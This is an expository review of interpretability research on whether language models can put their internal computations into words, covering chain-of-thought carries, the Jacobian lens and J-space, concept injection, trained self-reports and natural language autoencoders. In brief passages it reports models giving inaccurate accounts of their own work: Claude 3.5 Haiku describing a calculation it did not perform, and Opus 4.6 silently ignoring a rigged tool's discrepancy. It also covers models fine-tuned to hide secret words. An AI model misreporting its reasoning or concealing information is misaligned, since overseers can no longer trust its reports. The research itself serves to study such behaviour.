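Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote its explanation after its answer, so the explanation could not have produced the 95. A chain of thought, by contrast, is working that a model writes out before its answer. Each new token depends on the earlier ones, so a written carry can affect the result even if the model has no usable carry in its activations.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested this on Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, using sums of two-, four- and six-digit numbers. Dalton compared versions saved after three successive stages of training: imitating example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Only the last version was significantly more accurate when it wrote out its working. On the problems for which it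 finished its reply both with and without working, its accuracy rose from 86.9 per cent without working to 93.1 per cent with it.

Dalton first looked for carries in the activations. At the end of the prompt, probes could tell whether a column would receive a carry about 74 per cent of the time in the last version, compared with 57 per cent for always guessing the more common case. But Dalton could not control the answer through this information:

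- Pushing activations along the probe's direction had no more effect than pushing them in random directions.
- Swapping a larger, learned part of the activations between problems produced the intended answer in 12.5 per cent of cases at best.
- Copying the activations of eight whole tokens from a problem with the opposite carry never produced it.

These failures don't rule out a carry spread over more tokens or layers.

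The written carries were easier to manipulate. Dalton let the model continue a partly written solution but blocked its attention to chosen statements. Hiding the statement that used a carry, such as "2 + 4 + 1 (carry)", did little more damage than hiding a random one, probably because the statement before it usually gave the carry as well. Hiding both reduced the last version's accuracy from 92.9 to 53.6 per cent, while hiding a random pair reduced it to 78.6 per cent. The sample was small, and hiding the carry statements also disturbed other digits and sometimes stopped the model from finishing, so the missing carry may not account for the whole drop.

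Wrong working had an even clearer effect. On ten problems, the earliest and last versions could both answer correctly without working, but the earliest version had written working that led to a wrong answer. When Dalton gave both versions this working to read, the earliest repeated the wrong answer on all ten problems and the last on seven.

The working also affected the models' answers, rather than just accompanying answers they had already settled on. When Dalton cut solutions off at various points and demanded an immediate answer, the models were often right before any working, much less accurate partway through, and accurate again near the end.

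Written steps can cause an answer, but a model doesn't always carry out the steps it writes. In one case Anthropic describes, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the cosine of a large number. It wrote that it had run a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one in its activations. Even when a model does use a step it wrote, the step doesn't show how the model computed the result. For example, a model might write "2 + 4 + 1 = 7" and use the 7 in the next line without describing how it added the numbers.

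### Comparing numbers

Sometimes a model has trouble giving even the correct answer, although its activations contain the information needed for it. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models which of two numbers was larger when only one was in scientific notation, as with 5.7 × 10² and 580. The models compared numbers in the same notation perfectly, but seven small open-weight models got only 50 to 70 per cent of the mixed pairs right (guessing would give 50). A linear probe trained on the activations at the end of the question was right at least 93 per cent of the time.

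| Model | Answers | Probe | Answers after training on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 53.4% | 93.5% | 87.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 95.6% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 97.4% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% |

Mistral-7B and Llama 2 7B almost always named the second number, whatever the two numbers were. The larger GPT-4.1, which the researchers could not probe, answered 94.2 per cent correctly.

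Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge that a probe can find information the model never uses. The probe might even make the comparison itself, because the models represent the logarithm of each number's size along a line, and a linear probe could in principle subtract one from the other. For four of the seven models, however, the probe did much better on close pairs than subtracting the estimated sizes, which suggests that those models had already made the comparison.

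Training on the task raised average accuracy from 57.3 to 91.6 per cent. Also training the activations to make the comparison easier for a probe to read raised it to 94.8 per cent. The low scores therefore partly reflect a lack of training in answering this kind of question. Yuchi and colleagues also suggest that the comparison may form too late in the network to help with the answer, because accuracy was higher in models where probes already worked better in the first three layers. A probe's success doesn't show whether the comparison reaches the J-space, the part of a model's activations that is poised to be put into words.

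## Which internal states a model can put into words

Yuchi and colleagues found models whose activations held the right answer to a question that the models often got wrong. Explaining such a gap requires knowing which activations can shape what a model says. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) proposed a tool for finding these activations, the Jacobian lens. It takes the activations at one point inside a model and lists the words they make the model more likely to say, immediately or later. The researchers applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated the key results on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

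### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens, an earlier and simpler tool, skips the remaining layers and converts activations straight into logits, much as Zhou and colleagues did with GPT-2-XL. It works fairly well in late layers, but its output is often gibberish in earlier layers because they arrange information differently from the last layer.

The Jacobian lens first estimates what the remaining layers would do. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here it records how much each number in the final residual stream changes when a number at an earlier layer goes up slightly. Gurnee and colleagues calculated this table for a thousand passages of ordinary text and averaged the results:

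J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

Here h(t) is the residual stream at the chosen layer and token position t, and h_final(t′) is the final residual stream at the same position or any later one. Each layer has its own J. To read an activation h, the lens multiplies it by J and then applies the model's usual last steps:

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

W is the matrix that produces the logits, norm is a rescaling, and softmax turns logits into probabilities. Leaving out J gives the logit lens.

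The averaging separates words an activation generally promotes from words it promotes only in one context. Suppose a small push in one direction raises the score of "spider" by 3 in one passage and by 1 in another. The average is 2, so the lens links that direction to "spider". A push in another direction might raise the score by 4 in one passage and lower it by 4 in the other, which averages to zero.

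*J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, compares the two lenses on the input "the animal that spins webs has" in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. The logit lens shows "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26. The Jacobian lens shows "spiders" at layer 21, ranks it first from layers 22 to 24, and then shows "legs" and "claws".

### The J-space

The lens assigns a direction, called a J-lens vector, to every token in the model's vocabulary. There are more of these vectors than dimensions in the residual stream, so enough of them together could reconstruct almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that are weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. An activation's J-space component is the closest such sum, and the remainder lies outside the J-space.

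About 25 vectors are typically active at once in the middle layers, and they account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the activations. The number of separate ideas is smaller, because several vectors often express the same idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present in the J-space at any time, and only one or two in a single layer.

The contents become readable about 38 per cent of the way through the model. In the last few layers, from about 92 per cent, they mostly predict the next token.

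### Changing what the model reports

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer", and the model then gave that answer. When they swapped the activations' coordinates along the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors and changed nothing else, the model said it had thought of rugby.

The lens picks out directions that affect what a model says, so they should be expected to affect its reports. Testing whether the rest of the activations could have the same effect is more informative. The researchers built a fuller representation of each concept from the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about" that concept. Only 6 to 7 per cent of this representation's variance lay in the J-space. They then repeated the experiment separately with the parts inside and outside the J-space, keeping the size of the change the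 same.

The researchers ran a similar test on reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider without mentioning it. For this test, they represented each unspoken concept by its average activation over prompts that implied it in different ways. Swapping the representation of "spider" for that of "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

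| What the researchers swapped | Naming the chosen item | Reasoning through an unspoken step |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the concept | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the J-space part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

For naming, the table gives the share of trials in which the new item was among the model's five most likely answers. For reasoning, it gives the share in which the answer implied by the new concept became the most likely one. Later layers can recreate a concept in the J-space after someone has changed it elsewhere. The last row shows that the effect almost disappeared when the researchers prevented this.

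The results for reasoning are more surprising, since the definition of the lens doesn't mention reasoning. Swapping the concept also took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17 per cent of the model's depth. This rules out the simple objection that the vector for "spider" might already contain a bit of "8", because in that case both swaps should work at the same depth.

### Skills that bypass the J-space

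The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and set it several tasks that depend on the language. They then replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text.

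The word "Spanish" was present in the J-space during all of these tasks, including the ones that the swap did not affect.

In another experiment, information about line length was missing from the J-space until the model needed to talk about it. When Claude continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it starts new lines in about the right place, so it must track their length. The researchers compared this task with two questions about the length. In each case, they changed any number in the forties to the corresponding number in the sixties.

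| Task | Numbers in the J-space | Normal response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | None | Line break in the right place | Unchanged |
| Say how long the line is | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

This resembles the addition puzzle, because the model uses a quantity skilfully without having it available to report. Here, however, asking the model about the quantity was enough to bring it into the J-space. Results were similar across 11 passages.

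The J-space can also conflict with the rest of the activations. When the researchers showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python, "python" rose sharply in the lens. The output of a probe for the actual programming language, which ignored the J-space, hardly changed, although it did change for real Python code. A report drawn from the J-space could therefore misdescribe information that the model represents correctly elsewhere.

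To see what the model could do without the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token position, across a range of layers. They kept the vectors for words that the intact model was likely to output next, so that the ablation would not simply block its answers. At the highest ablation strength, accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell almost to zero. The model did about as well as before at judging whether sentences were grammatical, classifying sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage.

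Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, slightly oversimplifies when it describes the abilities that suffered as those requiring higher-order thinking. Performance on translation and open trivia questions fell below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5, though neither task obviously needs more deliberate thought than a multiple-choice exam. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict which tasks will depend on the J-space. *J-Space* adds that stronger ablations, or ablations in later layers, can make the model's text less coherent, so fluent writing is not entirely independent of the J-space.

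The ablation hurt the model's performance on mathematics problems much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. Presumably the written steps did some of the work that the J-space would otherwise have done. Dalton's experiments with written carries in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct also suggest this.

### Results of arithmetic without the steps

The J-space does contain arithmetic. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 without writing it down while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine", and in later layers "seven". The copied sentence contained neither number. In a related test, the answer to such a problem ranked among the lens's top five words at some point in 95 per cent of trials. This fell to 72 per cent when the model also had to keep something else in mind, such as citrus fruit.

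In a longer calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number 21 reached the top of the lens's list about 71 per cent of the way through Opus 4.5, followed by 42 at about 79 per cent and 49 in the final layers. The researchers checked these depths without the lens by adding the average difference between activations for two values of an intermediate result. Changing 21 or 42 in this way altered the final answer only near the depth where the lens had shown that number.

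They also drew an attribution graph of the same calculation in Sonnet 4.5, using J-lens vectors as its features, and tested it with swaps.

| Swap in the J-space | Answer expected if later steps use the new value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 21 becomes 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | 133 becomes the most likely answer |
| 42 becomes 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | 70 becomes the most likely answer |
| "doubled" becomes "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | 70 becomes the most likely answer |
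| 7 becomes another number | 42 plus that number | More likely than before, but 49 stays on top |
| 4 or 17 becomes another number | A different first sum | Almost no effect |

Replacing 21 with 63 led to a different answer than replacing 42 with 63, so the model was using each number at its proper stage of the calculation. The result of 4 + 17, however, appears in the J-space already computed, with some input from a feature for 17 and none from a feature for 4. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that this addition takes place outside the J-space.

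That would help explain Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistaken account of how it added 36 and 59. If its J-space held the answer but not the steps, the explanation would have to come from somewhere else, as Lindsey and colleagues suggested. This is only a plausible guess, because the J-space researchers studied newer models and did not ask them how they had added.

They also didn't test whether the steps that Lindsey and colleagues found inside a single addition, such as "near 92" and "ends in 5", appear in the J-space while a model is adding. They did apply the lens to the weights of some features for two-digit addition. One is active when a sum ends in 95. Its input weights favour numbers that end in 5 and numbers whose last two digits are close to 95, and its output weights favour numbers that end in 95. The lens can therefore help a researcher see how the feature combines two clues, but this doesn't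 mean that the model can report either of them.

The definition of the J-space may exclude a step such as "ends in 5". A hundred of the numbers from 0 to 999 end in 5, and a sum of at most 25 J-lens vectors can't represent them all individually. The model might still represent the idea through a few related words, but nobody has shown that it does.

A separate experiment also gives a reason to doubt that the first addition lies wholly outside what the model can report from. The researchers swapped the subjects of simple questions. The model gave the answer that fitted the new subject in 42 of 48 swaps between countries, but in none of 48 swaps between small numbers at normal strength. Perhaps the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or perhaps the J-lens vectors for them don't match the directions the model uses. In the second case, swapping the lens's "4" and "17" would fail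 even if the model could report both numbers.

### What outside researchers made of it

Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues (2026) broadly accept that the J-space is special. Their reply appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection of replies that Anthropic invited. The "global workspace" in the title comes from a theory of consciousness that Dehaene and Naccache, both neuroscientists, helped to develop. In this theory, most of the brain's processing is unconscious, and a thought becomes conscious when a shared workspace makes it available to many separate processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

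Dehaene and Naccache connect the J-space with the false report about addition. They note that human introspection is largely limited to slow, step-by-step thought and suggest that the J-space has a similar limit, though they say the parallel is not yet well documented.

Neel Nanda, who led the modular addition work, is convinced that models have something like a working memory and that the lens gives partial access to it. But in his commentary he distinguishes methods that find a model's variables from methods that find its algorithm, and he says the lens finds variables. A researcher who sees 21 followed by 42 can infer that the model doubled the number, but can't tell from the list of words how it did so.

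Nanda and two colleagues also tried to reproduce the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported, and the experiments on unspoken concepts in other languages worked, but the arithmetic experiments failed. Nanda thinks the replication may have contained errors or the model may be less capable. Another possible reason is that the model reads numbers one digit at a time, as Qwen3-4B does, in which case 21 has no J-lens vector of its own. For now, the evidence that intermediate results appear in the J-space comes from studies of Claude models by the company that makes them.

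In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness accept that some representations are unusually available for reasoning and report, but they are not yet convinced that these form a single system. Some might be available because they are useful for arithmetic and others because they are useful for creative writing, with little connection between them.

Gurnee and colleagues also describe limits of the lens. It can show only concepts that fit in one token, so "blackmail" appears as the fragment "black". They partly solved this with a variant that covers a prepared list of about 12,700 words. The lens doesn't show how concepts relate, and some of its lists make no sense to a human reader. The researchers also don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space. Because of these limits, and because a well-practised behaviour might never show up in the lens,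 they recommend it as one of several aids for auditing models.

### Reporting an injected concept

Researchers can also test what a model can report by adding a known concept to its activations and asking about it. They then know the right answer, which is rarely true of a model's ordinary states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey recorded a model's activations for a word, subtracted the average for other words, and added the difference to the model's activations in a new conversation. Lindsey then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and injection strength.

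Gurnee and colleagues adapted this test to the J-space. They told the model that they might have injected a thought, and they started its reply with a claim that it had detected one, so it only had to name the thought. Its most likely answer was "elephant" when nothing was injected. When they added the vector for "lightning" while the model read the question, it answered "lightning". The injection didn't make the model more likely to say "lightning" elsewhere in its reply.

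The model named the injected concept in most trials across 100 concepts. It rarely did so when the researchers injected the part of a concept outside the J-space, even at several times the strength. Lindsey's injections probably worked through the J-space too, since the researchers built these concepts using Lindsey's method.

The reports also depended on a small group of attention heads that copy J-space contents from one token position to another. When the researchers switched off the top 1 per cent of such heads in the middle layers, the share of correct reports fell from 54 to 9 per cent. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did not reduce it.

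Naming an injected concept is different from noticing the injection. In Gurnee and colleagues' version, the reply already included the claim that the model had noticed something, so the result shows only that the model could identify the concept. Lindsey asked the model both to notice the injection and to name the concept.

Singh and colleagues question the claim about noticing. They find that models detect that something is unusual, but not that someone has intervened on their activations. The test question supplies the idea of an injection, so a model may answer "yes, I detect an injected thought" when it has detected only that something is odd. To show that a model detects interventions specifically, a test has to include other anomalies and check that the model doesn't report those as interventions too.

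Ferrara reported an even less favourable result in August 2026. Eight open-weight models did no better than chance at reporting interventions, while probes reached accuracies of 95.8 and 75.0 per cent. The activations therefore contained traces of the interventions, but the models didn't use them in their answers.

These findings don't contradict the success with "lightning". Gurnee and colleagues injected directions into a large Claude model and asked it which word was there. They had selected those directions for their effect on what the model says. Ferrara asked other models about the intervention itself. An intervention could leave a trace that a probe can find but that never enters the J-space, so the model would have nothing to report from. This explanation is untested, and testing it would require applying the Jacobian lens to the models that failed. Models fine-tuned to report on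 themselves might do better.

Even a perfect score on such tests would be weak evidence of whether a model can describe how it adds. An injected concept is a single direction that the researcher holds steady, often at a greater strength than would occur naturally, and in most of these experiments it corresponds to an ordinary word. Addition takes place over many layers, with one set of features acting on another, and some of the intermediate quantities have no common name. A model can identify "lightning" from its activations at one moment, but to describe its addition it would also need information about how those activations came about.

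The line-length experiment comes closer to an ordinary state, since the model had to work out the number 46 itself instead of having it injected. The swap to 65 showed that the model's answer depended on an internal value. But the model reported only the length of the line, which is a fact about the text, and not how it had counted the characters.

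## Training models to describe their own computation

Most of the models discussed so far were not trained to describe themselves, which may be why they describe their arithmetic badly. A model might report the function it has learned, the factors that influenced a decision, or the algorithm behind an output. Training has led to fairly accurate reports of functions and factors, but so far only to reports about isolated parts of an algorithm.

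### Stating a learned function

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) further trained (fine-tuned) GPT-3.5 on short Python files. Each file gave one input and one output of a function with a meaningless name such as "rkadzu", which might, for example, turn 19 into 6. The files never described the function, and no single file was enough to work it out.

When the researchers later asked what the function computes, the model could answer with code that divides by 3 and rounds down. It could also define other functions, such as adding 14, though it failed to learn some of the 19 functions tested. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers checked how often the model gave the same definition when asked about one of the other functions. In a harder version, the outputs came from a random mixture of two unnamed functions. The model could still list both, for example x −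 1 and 3x.

These answers give the function but not the algorithm. GPT-3.5's original training presumably included many examples of division by 3, so the fine-tuning may only have attached a new name to a concept the model had already learned. A model could learn in the same way to report that it adds modulo 113. But the input-output pairs would be the same whether it used angles or a lookup table, so it could not learn from them which method to report.

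### Reporting the weights behind a decision

A report of what mattered in a decision seems closer to the process. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested such reports on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for instance, was always choosing between condos. The two options differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the character preferred the option with the higher score:

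score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Here each x is the value of an attribute, rescaled so that attributes are comparable, and each w is a random weight between −100 and 100. So Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, and common sense was no help in guessing the weights.

The researchers fine-tuned the models on 50 choices per character without showing them the weights. They then estimated the weights each model was using by fitting the formula to its choices between new options. In separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it was weighing each attribute. The model could not see its earlier choices, so it could not work out the answer from them.

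| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Intended weights and weights used | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights used and weights reported by the original model, before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weights used and weights reported after fine-tuning on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Weights used and weights reported after further fine-tuning on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, the researchers trained each model on correct reports for half of the characters and tested it on the other half. This training also improved reports about preferences that the models had before any fine-tuning.

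The study's title calls the weights part of an internal process, which goes a little too far. The researchers recovered them from choices alone, without looking at activations. For a rule of this kind, the five weights completely define the function, so a model that reports them has described the function in detail. But the weights would be the same whether the model added up all five terms for each option and compared the totals, or compared the options one attribute at a time and kept a running balance. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the models arrive at their reports by introspection.

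### Whether the report and the decision share a cause

An accurate report may not be grounded in the state it describes. A model might learn Macbeth's preferences in two forms, one that drives its choices and one that it uses only for descriptions. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for evidence of this in Qwen3 models, whose weights are public. They left each model's own weights unchanged and trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, on the choices alone.

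The largest model, Qwen3-32B, learned to choose well long before it could report accurately. In a copy saved early in training, its choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with the weights it used at only about 0.25. In a later copy, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. This late jump in reporting accuracy resembles grokking, except that the improvement carried over to a task the model had not trained on. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well but never reported the new preferences accurately. The reports of the 4B and 8B models ended up negatively correlated with their choices, which nobody has explained.

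The two copies of the largest model also differed in where they stored the preferences. When the researchers removed the adapter from successive layers, the later copy's choices and reports responded five or six layers earlier than the other copy's. They suspect that a model can report a preference only if the preference is available early enough for later layers to put it into words. Yuchi and colleagues had suggested something similar about number comparisons that form late in a network.

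A further experiment supports this idea. Qwen3-14B reported poorly when the adapter covered all 40 of its layers. When Atkinson and colleagues restricted the adapter to the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, the model had to store the preferences early, and its reports became much more accurate.

The researchers then tried to tell accurate reporters from inaccurate ones without reading the reports. For each of 32 new characters, they trained one small adapter on the early copy and another on the later copy, using the same choices. Both adapters in each pair chose well, but only the one on the later copy reported accurately. The researchers estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to the choices and, separately, to the reports. They compared the two sets of estimates using cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated.

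| | Accurate reporters | Inaccurate reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Layer most important for choices | 38 | 49 |
| Layer most important for reports | 38 | 38 |

Because these contributions are estimates, the researchers checked them with an intervention. They kept only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task, switched off the rest, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task remained. Inaccurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as accurate ones to recover the same share of the effect.

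This is some of the best evidence so far that a model's report about itself can depend on the same stored information as the behaviour it describes. The evidence is stronger for groups of models than for individual ones, because the two groups' similarity scores overlap. A model that reported accurately but had a low score might have produced the right answer through a separate mechanism. In this comparison, all the models that reported accurately were also built on the copy with more training, so other effects of that training may have contributed to the difference.

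A report can also share a cause with a choice without describing the steps that led to the choice. The accurate reports draw on a stored preference and state it, but they don't describe how the model combines five attributes into a choice. For arithmetic, the same kind of comparison could still show whether any of the features that produce 95 also influence the words "I carried the 1", which Lindsey and colleagues did not trace.

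### Learning from interpretability experiments

To train a model to report on its internals, researchers need correct reports for it to learn from. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) got these reports from interpretability experiments on a target model. They then trained an explainer model, either a copy of the target or a different model, to predict the experiments' findings.

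| Task | Example of a question | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Feature description | What kind of text activates this direction? | An automatic description based on texts that activate it |
| Activation patching | How does the answer to "Paris is the capital of" change if activations from "Rome is the capital of" replace the ones at this word and layer? | Making the swap |
| Input ablation | Would the answer to this multiple-choice question change without the line "Hint: B"? | Removing the hint |

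The training signal is the usual loss, computed here from the probability that the explainer gives to the correct report.

When a question concerns a direction or an activation, the explainer receives that vector as input in place of a word's embedding, so it does not observe its own activations as they occur. Training also changes the explainer while the target stays fixed, so a model that explains "itself" is explaining a copy of itself from before this training.

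The target model in the first task was Llama 3.1 8B. Its features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. The first column of results shows how closely the descriptions of new features matched the existing labels, as judged by another language model. The second column covers whole activations, which were not part of the training, and shows how well a simulator could predict from a description where the activation pattern would appear in a text. A perfect score is 100 in both columns.

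| Explainer | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without this training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Llama 3.1 8B also learned from little data. With 0.8 per cent of the training features, it reached 71 to 89 per cent of its final scores, depending on the measure. This was roughly as good as the simple method of copying the label of the most similar feature in the full training set.

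Two close relatives of the target described its features as well as the target did. Song and colleagues had found the same pattern in judgments about grammar. The pattern suggests that the lead over Qwen3-8B comes from similarity to the target, although Li and colleagues interpret the lead as privileged access.

The results for Llama 3.1 70B support the same conclusion. Its activation vectors are longer than the target's, so a conversion step has to translate the target's vectors for it. The larger model scored 63.9 on new features when this step started from random values, and 74.1 when the researchers first trained the step to match up the two models' activations. A different model can therefore do much better once it has the target's vectors in a familiar format. A copy of the target has the practical advantage of using the right format from the start, which doesn't require any special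 insight into itself.

*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, also suggests that models already have much of this ability. The paper describes an adapter with only a few thousand parameters, trained on pairs of vectors and known descriptions. Adding it makes the model's explanations of vectors much more reliable, even though the model is otherwise unchanged.

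For the other two tasks, Qwen3-8B was the target. The table shows how often each explainer's prediction matched the result of the experiment exactly.

| Explainer | Activation patching | Input ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B without this training | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted in only 8.6 per cent of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had chosen questions so that removing it changed the answer about half the time. Training clearly helped, but the only other explainer in this comparison came from a different model family. The results therefore cannot separate the effect of a model's access to its own computation from the effect of the explainer's similarity to the model it explains.

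All three tasks concern the evidence that researchers use to reconstruct an algorithm. An explainer might learn to describe a direction as responding to sums ending in 5, and to predict how replacing that direction would change the answer. Researchers would still have to choose which directions to ask about and work out how they work together.

### How far the labels can be trusted

A trained report can be checked only to the extent that its training labels are correct. Labels from patching and input ablation are reliable because they record experimental results. Labels that describe features are interpretations, and many are poor. Li and colleagues had a person examine 100 of the explainer's descriptions that had received the lowest possible score. Only about 27 per cent were clear mistakes by the explainer, while about 44 per cent scored low because the labels were vague or incorrect. For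 example, the explainer correctly described a feature active on phrases such as "rather than" as marking contrasts, but the feature was officially labelled as marking technical terms.

The researchers could tell this label was wrong by looking at the texts that activate the feature. A mistake that appears throughout the labels would be harder to notice, because the explainer would learn it, repeat it for new features and still score highly. Li and colleagues therefore recommend checking trained reports against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

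The problem would be worse for whole algorithms, because researchers can disagree about the right label even for a tiny network, as they did over the Clock and the Pizza. If they trained a model to report that it uses the Clock, its score would measure whether it had learned their description, but not whether that description was correct.

### Describing activations without labels

An activation verbalizer is a language model trained to describe activations in ordinary language. Most earlier verbalizers learned from examples with known answers, but Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train one without them. Their natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of a word and writes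 a short text about it. The reconstructor sees only this text and tries to recover the activation:

h → text → ĥ

The two parts train together to reduce the squared distance between h and ĥ. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for texts that lead to better reconstructions. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

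FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A system that always guessed the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1.

This objective does not require readable English, so the researchers first trained both parts on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. This gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, they penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from the style of those summaries. The finished systems for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

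The descriptions can reveal things that a model does not write. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The description at the line break, before the model had started the second line, mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. In about half of the attempts, the second line then ended with "mouse" or a word that rhymes with it.

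In one arithmetic case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a problem with the answer 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later relied on that result. An attribution graph supported this, showing that features for "ends with 91" were already active while the model was reading the problem.

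The verbalizer helped establish when the model had its answer, but not how it calculated that answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their method currently gives no insight into the algorithms a model implements. The method describes one activation at a time, so, like the Jacobian lens, it is better suited to finding variables than algorithms.

The descriptions also contain many false details. For example, when the text was about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the text never mentions. Such errors did not become rarer with training. The researchers found broad themes more reliable than details, and claims that recur at several positions more reliable than claims that appear once. They could test this only for claims about the text, because claims about the model's own processing can't be checked by rereading the text.

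### Where the descriptions come from

A fluent description might come from the verbalizer's own knowledge instead of the target's activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested this on two earlier verbalization methods in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using questions such as which currency a country has. A model given the original text instead of activations matched the better of the two methods with Llama 3.1 8B (both averaged 64 per cent) and beat it with a Ministral model (68 against 61 per cent). In another experiment, they gave the verbalizer knowledge that the target lacked, and the verbalizer often answered from that knowledge.

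These tests show that a correct description may need no information from inside the target, but later experiments with natural language autoencoders suggest that activations can contribute some. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on four models, each with three versions fine-tuned to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The verbalizers came from the original models and had not been trained on the fine-tuned versions. Because all three versions of a model received the same text, a verbalizer that only repeated the text could not have told them apart, yet the descriptions named the right secret word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions.

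In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used the difference between the activations of a secret-keeping model and those of its original version. They too recovered the secret word for most of their models.

There is similar evidence about what a model can infer but fails to report. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes a test with English essays by speakers of nine languages. Qwen3-8B was generally better at identifying attributes such as the writer's native language from descriptions of its activations than from the text itself, and this held for almost all of the 32 ways of asking. But a verbalizer can name a single fact, such as a native language or a secret word, without describing any procedure.

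### Identifying a state without explaining it

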